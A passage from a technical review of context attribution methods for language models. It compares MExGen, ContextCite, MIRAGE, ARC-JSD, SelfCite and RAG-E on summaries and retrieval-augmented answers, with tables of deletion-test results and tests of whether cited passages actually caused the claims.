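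Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the relevant sentences for each statement by deleting sentences one at a time. In Llama-3-8B's summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, 95% of statements had 11 or fewer relevant sentences. For answers to Natural Questions, 95% had 6 or fewer, even though the Wikipedia articles in that sample averaged 103 sentences and the news articles only 32. By the $k \log d$ rule, finding 11 relevant sentences out of 32 requires over a third more ablations than finding 6 out of 103. The true number of influential sentences may be higher, because single deletions can miss a sentence if the article repeats its facts elsewhere.

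A source is harder to find when the summary rewords it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show a summary in which the model copied the phrase "further skeletal remains" from the article but replaced "M54", the name of a road, with "motorway". A search for matching words would find the source of the phrase but not of "motorway". MExGen found both because it measures how removing text from the article affects the summary.

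Attribution can also help models write summaries. *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning* (2025) investigates using ContextCite to choose the sentences that guide a model's summary of a long document. A poor ranking of the document's sentences would then affect both the summary and any later attempt to check it.

### MExGen's deletion tests

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on CNN/DailyMail and on XSUM, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. They generated the summaries with DistilBART (306 million parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and Llama-3-8B. They used 1,000 articles from each collection for DistilBART and 500 for the larger models. They also tested MExGen on short answers to questions from SQuAD, where the context is a single paragraph.

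MExGen was compared with two existing perturbation methods. PartitionSHAP, part of the SHAP software library, divides the text into spans of tokens and estimates a Shapley value for each. CaptumLIME is a version of LIME for generated text. Both ran the model at least as many times as MExGen did.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the area under the perturbation curve, using the version in which a larger area is better. They deleted text in order of score per token, highest first, until at least 20% of the tokens were gone. A five-token phrase with a score of 1 would therefore be deleted before a 20-token sentence with a score of 2.

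For DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large, the evaluation measured the fall in the log-probability of the original output. The service used for Flan-UL2 and Llama-3 returned only text, so for those models the evaluation used SUMM, a measure that works much like BARTScore with DistilBART as the second model. SUMM was chosen because PartitionSHAP also uses it, and this choice slightly favours PartitionSHAP. Because the measures differ, areas can be compared only within the same row of the table.

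| Dataset | Model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/DailyMail | DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
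| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

These figures are from the version published in July 2025 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' earlier preprint has different figures and doesn't include Llama-3.

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows. The best version's lead in those rows ranged from 7% for Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD to 52% for DistilBART on CNN/DailyMail.

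The exception was Flan-UL2 on CNN/DailyMail, where PartitionSHAP had an area of 33.2 and MExGen 32.1. MExGen was still ahead for the first 5% of tokens deleted. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that PartitionSHAP caught up because it removes larger groups of text when computing its scores, which may help it find larger changes. Repeated facts could produce this pattern, since their effect appears only when every copy is removed, but the experiment didn't test for repetition.

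Leave-one-out came surprisingly close to the more elaborate algorithms. For Llama-3 on XSUM, its area was 22.1, compared with 22.4 for C-LIME. This is partly because every version of MExGen used leave-one-out to score sentences for the larger models. With DistilBART, C-LIME and L-SHAP scored the sentences too, and the gap was wider. L-SHAP's area was 5% larger than leave-one-out's on XSUM and 11% larger on CNN/DailyMail.

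Leave-one-out also needs far fewer runs than C-LIME, so it is a sensible default for summaries when each run takes a lot of compute. The cases where it outperforms PartitionSHAP also suggest that much of MExGen's advantage comes from dividing the text into sentences and phrases, rather than from C-LIME or L-SHAP.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues could run CaptumLIME only for DistilBART on XSUM. C-LIME clearly outperformed it there, although both methods scored the same units and had similar numbers of runs. This supports C-LIME's rule of removing only a few units at a time, at least when the test deletes no more than about a fifth of the article.

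### When the model returns only text

Many users of closed models see only text, not log-probabilities, so it matters whether scores based on text similarity resemble scores based on log-probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed C-LIME scores both ways and compared them using rank correlation and cosine similarity. Rank correlation compares how the two sets of scores order all the units in the text, while cosine similarity depends mostly on the units with the largest scores. Both equal 1 when the two sets match perfectly.

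| Text measure | XSUM, rank correlation | XSUM, cosine | SQuAD, rank correlation | SQuAD, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Logical entailment | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| SUMM | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| BARTScore | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.84 |

The XSUM figures are for DistilBART and the SQuAD figures are for Flan-T5-Large. On SQuAD, the rank correlations are below 0.4 but the cosine similarities are above 0.8, probably because text measures and log-probabilities give similar scores to the few words or sentences that matter most but order the many that hardly matter differently. The cosine similarities are lower on XSUM, so text similarity seems to be a weaker substitute for log-probabilities on summaries than on short answers, although the difference between the models may also contribute.

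The text measures agree much better with one another. On XSUM, the rank correlation was 0.91 between embedding similarity and BERTScore, and 0.95 between SUMM and BARTScore. Agreement between two text measures is therefore little evidence that log-probabilities would give the same ranking.

Deletion tests on DistilBART's summaries were more encouraging. When the test measured log-probability, scores based on log-probability did best, as expected. But C-LIME with BERTScore still beat PartitionSHAP, even though PartitionSHAP used log-probabilities. Someone with text-only access can therefore use BERTScore to find the most influential passages, but shouldn't rely on the order of the rest. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities whenever they are available, because scores based on them also did well when the test used other measures.

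### Asking the model to explain itself

Asking the model which parts of the article it used takes less computation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried this with Granite-3.3-8B, a small open model from IBM, and DeepSeek-V3, a much larger one. They gave each model its own summary and the article, divided into numbered units, and asked it to list the most important 30% of the units in order. They then deleted text in that order and calculated the same area as before.

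| Dataset | Model | Measure | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Granite-3.3-8B | Log-probability | 18.9 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM | Granite-3.3-8B | BARTScore | 15.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Granite-3.3-8B | Log-probability | 17.3 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Granite-3.3-8B | BARTScore | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
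| CNN/DailyMail | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

C-LIME beat the models' own rankings every time, but DeepSeek-V3's ranking came close on CNN/DailyMail, where it tied with leave-one-out. The tie may overstate how good DeepSeek-V3's ranking is. On the same articles, C-LIME's lead over Granite's own ranking was 34% with BARTScore and 144% with log-probability. Monteiro Paes and colleagues couldn't reliably get log-probabilities from DeepSeek-V3, so we don't know whether C-LIME's lead over its ranking would also have been larger with that measure.

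The comparison also somewhat favours MExGen, which computed its scores with the same measure the test used, while the models ranked the text without any information about the test. Newer models may be better at this task. Still, a model's own list is a poor replacement for measurement when log-probabilities are available, as Granite's results show.

### What readers thought

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also ran a user study with 88 machine-learning practitioners from a large technology company, using DistilBART summaries of ten XSUM articles. Each participant read articles drawn at random from the ten and compared pairs of highlighted versions, in which colour showed each passage's score. The two versions in a pair came from different scalarizers or different algorithms. Participants said which version better explained how the model had generated the summary and which they preferred.

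Readers thought scores based on BERTScore explained the summary better than scores based on log-probability, by 57% to 35%, with the rest seeing no difference. They also preferred the scores based on BERTScore, by 64% to 31%. Both results were statistically significant and held for both algorithms, C-LIME and L-SHAP.

Their opinions of the algorithms didn't match the deletion test on the same model and dataset:

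| Algorithm | Area in the deletion test | Readers' ranking for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| L-SHAP | 13.8 | Lowest |
| C-LIME | 13.6 | Highest |
| PartitionSHAP | 9.4 | Middle |

Readers' judgements differed significantly only between C-LIME and L-SHAP (p = 0.011), which had almost the same area. Readers didn't clearly distinguish C-LIME from PartitionSHAP (p = 0.57), although C-LIME's area was 45% larger.

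Readers also had no clear preference on granularity. About 56% preferred highlighting that divided the important sentences into phrases and 44% preferred whole sentences, a difference that could be due to chance. Phrase-level scores may still be useful to someone who needs to find an exact detail, but readers' preferences in this study are not a strong reason to compute them.

The mismatch with the deletion test makes sense because the readers saw only the article, the summary and the highlighting. They could not know what DistilBART would have written without a highlighted passage, so they could judge only whether the passage looked like a reasonable basis for the summary, which is closer to corroboration than to cause.

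Suppose a model describes an accident victim as "a local man" only because the page header names a nearby town. A faithful method would highlight the header. A reader might think that was a mistake and prefer a method that highlighted the paragraph about the victim, even if the model would be just as likely to write "a local man" with that paragraph deleted.

A similar effect might explain the preference for BERTScore. Log-probability scores are higher for text that affected the exact wording of a summary, while BERTScore depends less on wording and more on meaning, which may be what readers look for. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their study measures how faithful an explanation seems, and that deletion tests measure faithfulness more directly. In a stronger reader study, people would use the highlighting to predict how the summary would change if a passage were missing, and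 researchers would then run the model to check.

Readers are better placed to judge corroborative attribution, because they can compare the source with the summary. In *Where did you get that?* (2025), analysts judged whether automatically chosen sentences supported the sentences of a summary. They found stronger support when the software chose sentences by comparing embeddings than when it used a model trained to recognise logical entailment. Support was also stronger for a hybrid system, in which GPT worked from sentences that another program had extracted, than for GPT alone. These results help in choosing a tool for checking summaries, but they don't show which sentences caused the model to write the summaries.

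### Gradient methods on summaries

Gradient methods have been tested on summaries far less than perturbation methods. In deletion tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues that included CNN/DailyMail summaries, ContextCite (2024) and AT2 (2025) each beat the L1 gradient norm. But the main charts for AT2 average the results on summaries with those on three sets of questions, so they don't show how large the gap was on summaries alone.

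Other recent work on model internals doesn't fill this gap. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) tests an attention-based method on 1,000 CNN/DailyMail examples, using Vicuna and Llama-3-8B. Removing the text that the method selected greatly changed the log-probability of the responses, so the text clearly mattered, but a gradient or perturbation method might have found text that mattered more. Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM uses gradients but explains one output token at a time, so a 30-token summary sentence would need 30 sets of scores and a rule for combining them.

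Summaries may be especially hard for simple gradient methods. A model can usually phrase a summary sentence in many ways, so its next-word probability is often spread over several words even when the possible phrasings all state the same facts. The gradient of the log-probability would then mostly reflect the choice of wording, as in the earlier example of the bridge. Gradients of the log-odds might correct this, and contrastive gradients could help explain why the summary gives one name or number rather than another.

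These methods and integrated gradients still need to be compared directly with leave-one-out, C-LIME and ContextCite, using the same summaries, the same sentences as sources, and log-probability after deletion as the measure. Monteiro Paes and colleagues couldn't have included gradients for Flan-UL2 or Llama-3, which they accessed through a text-only service, but they could have for DistilBART, which they ran from downloaded weights. Compute is not a major obstacle either, since simple gradient scores for a three-sentence summary should take no longer than ContextCite's 32 runs.

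## Retrieval-augmented answers: finding evidence, checking claims and pruning passages

In many question-answering datasets, annotators have marked the passages or sentences that support each answer, so researchers can compare attribution scores with this evidence. They can also use the scores to check answers or shorten the context, then measure whether the RAG system improves.

### MIRAGE: from answer tokens to citations

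Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose MIRAGE, a gradient method that adds citations to a finished answer. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on the answer twice, once with the retrieved passages and once with none of them. At each answer token $y_i$, measure how far the model's predictions shift.
2. Keep the tokens with the largest shifts, which are the ones that depend on the context.
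3. For each of these tokens, find the token $y_i^*$ that the model would have chosen without the passages.
4. Score each context token by how strongly it affects the choice between $y_i$ and $y_i^*$.
5. Keep the highest-scoring context tokens and cite the passages that contain them.

The first step uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

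$$m_i = \sum_v P_i(v) \log \frac{P_i(v)}{P'_i(v)}$$

Here $P_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$ with the passages, and $P'_i(v)$ is its probability without them. Suppose a model writes "The bridge opened in 1937". With the passages, it gives "1937" a probability of 0.9 and "1936" a probability of 0.1. Without them, these probabilities are reversed, so the divergence is 2.5 bits. If the passages only raise the probability of "opened" from 0.5 to 0.6, with "closed" as the alternative, the divergence is 0.03 bits. MIRAGE would therefore trace "1937" to the passages but not "opened".

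The fourth step is a version of Yin and Neubig's contrastive gradient. The score of context token $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \big\|\nabla_{x_j}\big(p(y_i) - p(y_i^*)\big)\big\|_2$$

so in the example it measures how much each context token affects the choice of "1937" over "1936". MIRAGE ranks the context tokens separately for each answer token, which keeps an uncertain verb from drowning out a confident date. The first step also removes every passage at once, so it can detect the influence of a fact that several passages repeat. Like other gradient norms, though, the score has no sign.

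MIRAGE needs a threshold for the second step. Qi and colleagues either tune it on annotated examples or set it one standard deviation above the average shift in the same answer. The latter needs no annotations, but it is relative to that average, so it will usually select a few tokens even when the passages hardly affected the answer.

### Agreement with annotators and entailment models

Qi and colleagues tested MIRAGE on XOR-AttriQA, a set of short factual questions in five languages. Annotators had marked whether each retrieved passage supported an answer written by CORA, a multilingual question-answering model. Because MIRAGE has to run on the model that wrote the answer, Qi and colleagues kept only the examples whose answers they could reproduce with CORA. This left 142 for tuning and 1,144 for testing.

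The MIRAGE paper compares its method with TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter entailment model that judges whether one text implies another. TRUE works best in English, so the paper tests it on both the original text and machine translations.

| Method | Average agreement with annotators | Lowest agreement in any language |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE, original languages | 68.0% | 33.8% (Bengali) |
| TRUE, translated into English | 84.2% | 81.7% (Russian) |
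| MIRAGE, tuned threshold | 86.7% | 83.0% (Finnish) |
| MIRAGE, untuned threshold | 83.4% | 80.1% (Finnish) |

Both MIRAGE rows use the top 5% of context tokens. With only the top three tokens, the untuned version fell to 79.0%.

Another test used ELI5, a set of open-ended questions that need answers several sentences long. Two small models from 2023, Zephyr 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, answered the questions using five retrieved passages, which they cited as they wrote. Qi and colleagues then replaced these citations with ones generated by MIRAGE, leaving the text unchanged. Because no human annotations were available, they used TRUE to judge the citations. Recall is the share of sentences supported by their cited passages, and precision is the share of citations that are relevant.

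| Model | Citations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | The model's own | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr 7B | MIRAGE | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | The model's own | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | MIRAGE | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

F1 combines precision and recall. MIRAGE clearly beat Zephyr's own citations, but on Llama 2 it had higher recall but lower precision than the model's citations. Much of its advantage came from sentences the models left uncited, which made up 55% of Zephyr's sentences and 62% of Llama 2's. Models trained to cite are harder to beat, so these results don't show that MIRAGE would improve on a current assistant's citations.

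### What annotated evidence leaves out

High agreement with annotators on XOR-AttriQA does not prove that a method found what the model used. TRUE takes only a passage and an answer as input, with no information about how CORA produced the answer, yet it agreed with annotators 84.2% of the time, slightly more often than the untuned version of MIRAGE. Similarly, tuning MIRAGE's threshold to match the annotations makes its citations better reflect which passages support the answer, but not necessarily which passages the model used to produce it.

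An example from ELI5 shows how the two can conflict. The question was how a library bar code sets off a security alarm. One retrieved passage explained that someone who accidentally sets off a home alarm can stop the siren by entering a code on the keypad. Zephyr wrote that entering the code on the keypad can *prevent* false alarms. Zephyr and TRUE both cited the passage, while MIRAGE cited nothing.

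Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE because the passage doesn't support the claim. But the model may well have got the keypad detail from that passage by misreading it, as in the earlier example of the medicine leaflet. If so, MIRAGE missed a cause that a contributive method should have cited. Deleting the passage and measuring the probability of the sentence would help settle the question.

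Annotated evidence is a better guide to what caused an answer when the model couldn't have answered from parametric memory and only one passage contains the answer, because the model then probably used that passage. Neither condition is safe to assume for questions about Wikipedia, which most language models have seen in training.

### ARC-JSD: comparing whole distributions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Response to Context*, delete one sentence at a time, as in leave-one-out, but compare the model's predictions for every token in the vocabulary. Their method, ARC-JSD, gives sentence $s_i$ the score

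$$\text{JSD}(s_i) = \sum_{t=1}^{|R|} \text{JSD}\big(P_t \,\|\, P_t^{(i)}\big)$$

where $P_t$ is the model's distribution for answer token $t$ with the full context, and $P_t^{(i)}$ is its distribution without the sentence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with their average, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + P')$:

$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, P') = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P' \,\|\, M)$$

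For the date of the bridge, the JSD is 0.53 bits. The JSD can never exceed 1 bit per token, whereas the KL divergence can grow without limit if a token's probability falls close to zero. Li and colleagues give this bound as a reason for choosing the JSD. In one of their examples, Qwen2-1.5B answers that "A mosquito has two wings", and the divergence is largest at the word "two".

The drawback of comparing whole distributions is that the score, like a gradient norm, has no sign. A sentence can also score highly just because it changed the probabilities of words the model didn't write.

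#### Accuracy and cost

The May 2025 version of the paper reports how accurately ARC-JSD and ContextCite find the relevant sentence. The table averages the results for four models: Qwen2 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion.

| Dataset | Average sentences in context | Accuracy, ARC-JSD | Accuracy, ContextCite | Runs, ARC-JSD | Runs, ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
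| TyDi QA | 4.8 | 80.6% | 74.9% | About 6 | 256 |
| HotpotQA | 51.1 | 75.0% | 62.1% | About 52 | 256 |
| MuSiQue | 93.6 | 70.2% | 56.9% | About 95 | 256 |

MuSiQue's questions, like HotpotQA's, require facts from several passages. ARC-JSD was more accurate for every model and dataset, and Li and colleagues report that it was up to three times faster.

ARC-JSD's speed advantage depends on giving ContextCite 256 runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found 32 runs sufficient in their deletion tests. With that many, ContextCite would need fewer runs than ARC-JSD on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, though its accuracy might be lower.

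The number of runs probably explains little of why ContextCite did worse than ARC-JSD on TyDi QA. Five sentences have only 32 possible combinations, so 256 random ablations will cover nearly all of them. The gap may instead arise because ContextCite's ablations remove about half the text rather than one sentence. Ordinary leave-one-out also removes one sentence at a time and uses the same runs as ARC-JSD, but the table omits it, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

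Like leave-one-out, ARC-JSD can also give a low score to a sentence whose facts are repeated elsewhere. For a MuSiQue question about the birth date of a member of the pop group Ratata, the sentence with Mauro Scocco's birth date scored 18.64, but the sentence identifying him as the group's singer scored only 0.11. Another sentence also linked him to the group, so deleting either sentence alone probably made little difference.

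Li and colleagues suggest flagging an answer as "low-evidence" when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, which they take to mean that the model either answered from parametric memory or received irrelevant passages. A fact repeated in the context could trigger this flag by mistake. Running the model with no context at all, as in MIRAGE, would help to separate the cases, because its predictions would shift if it had relied on the repeated fact.

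The threshold also needs checking against the software's output. The paper gives a score of 41.86 for a sentence behind the answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre". That answer is far too short to reach 41.86 at 1 bit per token, so the printed scores must be on a different scale from the formula.

#### Which heads and layers respond to the evidence

Li and colleagues then looked for the attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) that respond to the top-ranked sentence. An MLP is the part of each layer that processes each token separately. They used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate result into next-token probabilities as if it came from the final layer. For each head and MLP, they computed the JSD between these probabilities with and without the sentence.

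The most responsive heads were mostly in the higher layers, and the most responsive MLPs in the middle and higher layers. The logit lens may exaggerate this pattern, since results from early layers are often not yet in a form that the final step can decode.

Interventions give stronger evidence that these parts matter. Masking the ten most responsive heads changed the model's output by an average JSD of 2.23, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads, although the random results varied widely. In another test, on 200 HotpotQA questions, Li and colleagues weakened the top five heads and MLPs in Qwen2-7B by up to 30% when those parts weren't moving the model's prediction towards the answer. They counted an answer as a hallucination if the attributed text contained the correct answer but the model's answer contradicted it.

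| Setup | Hallucinations | Factual F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 13.4% | 76.1 |
| Top five heads and MLPs weakened | 8.2% | 75.9 |
| Five random heads and MLPs weakened | 12.7% | 69.4 |

On 200 questions, the drop from 13.4% to 8.2% is a difference of only about ten answers, so the result needs repeating on a larger sample and on other models.

### Using sources to check an answer

Attribution can help check an answer even when it identifies only the sources that caused it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reason that if the sources behind a statement don't support it, the statement is less likely to be correct. They used ContextCite to find the top sources for an answer, gave only those sources to the same model and asked whether the answer was correct. They used the model's probability of "yes" as a confidence score. This combines the two kinds of attribution, since ContextCite looks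 for the sources that caused the answer and the second step tests whether they support it.

The test of this procedure used Llama-3-8B's answers to 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. It measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. On both datasets, the paper's charts show a substantially higher AUC with the top sources than with the full context, though they don't print exact values.

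The comparison with the full context doesn't show that the improvement depends on finding causes. A shorter text is easier to check, so sentences chosen for their similarity to the answer might help just as much. Judging an answer only from the text that led to it is also risky. If a model took a wrong date from an outdated passage, ContextCite would select that passage, and the passage would confirm the date. The passage with the right date might never reach the checking step.

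### Pruning the context

Pruning the context to ContextCite's top sources can improve a model's answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer each question from the full context, then answer it again from only the top sources. They measured F1, here the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. Average F1 over 1,000 questions from each dataset rose when they kept 2 to 16 sources on HotpotQA or 8 to 128 on Natural Questions.

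Cohen-Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with AT2 on 4,000 HotpotQA questions, this time keeping or removing whole passages. Each question depends on two passages, and most of the others are distractors. The models answered much better when given only the two relevant passages than when given all of them, so pruning could improve answers considerably. Pruning with AT2 improved F1 more than pruning with averaged attention or a ContextCite-style linear model with 32 ablations.

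The two papers show these improvements only in charts, so it is hard to say how much a user would gain. The extra computation is clearer, since the system has to run the attribution and then generate a second answer.

Attribution can improve an answer even though the scores explain the first attempt, which may be wrong. This is probably because the model often gives some weight to the right passage even when distractors cause it to answer incorrectly, and removing most of the distractors lets that passage determine the second answer. Pruning can't help if the model completely ignored the right passage in its first answer. It should also help less with models that are better at ignoring irrelevant text than the small ones in these tests.

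### SelfCite: deletion effects as a training reward

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use deletion to teach a model to write better citations. If $r$ is a statement and $E$ is the set of sentences that the model cites for it, a good citation should meet two conditions. Deleting $E$ should make the statement less likely, and keeping only $E$ should leave it about as likely as before. Chuang and colleagues measure these effects as

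$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E), \qquad \text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

When we add them, the terms for the full context cancel:

$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

Suppose a statement has a log-probability of −1 with the full context, −5 without the cited sentences and −1.5 with only those sentences. The drop is 4, the hold is −0.5 and the reward is 3.5. Calculating the reward takes two model runs and no human annotation.

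Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that already writes citations after each statement. The simplest way to use the reward is best-of-N, in which the model writes ten possible citations for a statement and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. Chuang and colleagues also used these choices to train the model. For 2,000 questions, they paired its original response with the same response carrying the better citations, and trained it to prefer the second. The trained model writes improved citations directly, without any deletions.

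The chosen citations in the training pairs tended to be slightly longer than the originals, so training can teach the model to cite too much. Chuang and colleagues therefore added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations. Without this correction, the model did cite too much, and its precision on HotpotQA was 62.9 instead of 82.3.

On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of long documents, GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement and whether each citation was relevant.

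| Method | Average citation F1 |
|---|---|
| ContextCite, 32 runs | 64.3 |
| ContextCite, 256 runs | 68.9 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| LongCite-8B with best-of-N | 77.5 |
| LongCite-8B after SelfCite training | 77.9 |
| LongCite-8B after training, with best-of-N | 79.1 |

Both halves of the reward contributed. On HotpotQA, best-of-N raised F1 from 64.1 to 66.6 with only the drop, to 67.0 with only the hold, and to 68.8 with both. The training barely changed the correctness of the answers.

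The reward measures influence, but training on it also improved these scores, which measure support. This suggests that influence and support often coincide on these tasks. ContextCite's lower score doesn't mean that it was worse at finding causes, especially since it was explaining a different model's answers. A direct test would use questions the model hadn't seen and compare the effect of deleting its cited text before and after training.

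The reward is also less useful when a model can answer correctly without the context. The statement is then about as likely with only the cited sentences as it is with those sentences removed, so every candidate's reward is close to zero and the choice among them is nearly arbitrary. A different kind of test is needed to determine whether models cite passages for answers that actually came from their training.

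### Passages ranked high but little used

A RAG system also contains a retriever, which ranks passages for the generator, the model that writes the answer. *RAG-E* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, January 2026) compares how the two models use the passages. A later revision is titled *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*.

Integrated gradients were used to find which words made the retriever match a passage to the question. Nouns and names received much of the attribution, and the retrievers seemed to rely heavily on words that the question and the passage shared.

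Randl and colleagues estimate each passage's Shapley value for the generator. They run the generator on pairs of complementary subsets, so each passage appears in exactly one run of each pair. They fit Kernel SHAP to many random samples of the results and average the scores. In tests with five passages, where they could calculate exact Shapley values, this was more accurate than running Kernel SHAP once.

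The January version describes two kinds of mismatch. "Wasted retrieval" means the generator largely ignores the retriever's top passage, and "noise distraction" means it relies most on a passage the retriever ranked low. Across two datasets, with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B as generators, wasted retrieval affected 47.4% to 66.7% of questions and noise distraction affected 48.1% to 65.9%.

The revised version covers more generators and datasets. The table shows how often the retriever's top passage out of ten was not among the three that mattered most to the generator. Each cell gives results for two retrievers, DRAGON and Arctic Embed 2.

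| Generator | PopQA | TREC CAsT | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.5%, 76.5% | 40%, 34% | 23%, 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.0%, 74.5% | 32%, 35% | 16%, 21% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.5%, 41.5% | 47%, 45% | 41%, 38% |

If the two rankings were unrelated, the top passage in one would fall outside the top three in the other 70% of the time. On PopQA, the rankings for Llama and Qwen therefore matched the retriever's no better than chance, possibly because the models answered some questions from parametric memory. In that case, every passage has little influence and the order of the scores is mostly noise. The two rankings matched much better on QAMPARI, whose questions have many correct answers.

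Calling an ignored passage "wasted" assumes that it was relevant. If the retriever's top-ranked passage shares keywords with the question but doesn't contain the answer, the generator should ignore it. Someone auditing a RAG system would need to read some of the ignored passages to tell whether the error came from retrieval or generation.

Randl and colleagues also ran deletion tests on the attribution methods. LIME and the SHAP-based methods performed about equally well, and much better than ContextCite and MIRAGE. The researchers say this is because ContextCite and MIRAGE don't give separate scores for each output token. But ContextCite can score a single token if the user selects one, and MIRAGE scores tokens before it combines them into citations, so the gap may partly reflect how the researchers ran these methods.

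The revised paper also links agreement between retriever and generator to correct answers. Among answers that contained a correct label, high agreement was more than twice as common as low agreement on PopQA and more than four times as common on QAMPARI. This pattern could arise because easy questions lead the retriever to the right passage and the generator to the right answer. It therefore doesn't show that making a generator follow the retriever's ranking would improve its accuracy.

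## Edited-fact tests: did the cited passage produce the claim?

A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from parametric memory and then cite a passage that supports the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They count a citation as faithful only if the passage supports the statement and helped cause it. A reader who checks a post-rationalised citation may find nothing wrong, because the passage can still support the statement.

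The harm is clearer when the documents contradict the model's training data. If a company updates its price list but the model still gives the old price it learned in training, a citation to the new list makes the old price look current.

### Moving a citation with a few planted words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. The model answered questions from Natural Questions using five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered passage for that phrase, it had probably chosen the citation by matching words, regardless of whether the passage supported the claim.

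When the researchers added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for passages that the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for passages that it had cited for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) argue in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* that such rates need a control, because the model might have cited the altered passage anyway. They repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, altering passages by adding four words from the model's answer. When the model had already cited the passage for another sentence, its new answer cited that passage somewhere 79 to 90% of the time. Without the added words the rate was 100%, because they had chosen passages that the model cited. When they counted only citations attached to the right sentence, the rate was 11 to 20%. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations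 for the planted phrase itself, so this problem may not affect their 55%.

In Khan and Bhuyan's test of relevant but uncited passages, the control rate was zero, and the added words moved the citation for 9 to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 3% on a set of web questions. These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, but the two studies used different models and different rules for choosing the words and deciding which answers to count. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers, and none cited more faithfully than that model.

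In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of the answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still in the context. The added words clearly changed which passage the model cited. But the model could have read Ledger's name in the article both times, so the test doesn't show that the answer came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the altered summary contains the claim's words, so citing it could be a reasonable response to an instruction to answer from the passages.

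### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that decide whether to add a citation. They ran the model twice on each question, once with a document that answered it ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an unrelated document. After the answer, they measured the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop.

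They then used activation patching, which copies an intermediate result from one run into the other. If the preference for a bracket is 3 with the relevant document and −1 with the unrelated one, a patch that raises it from −1 to 1 restores half the difference.

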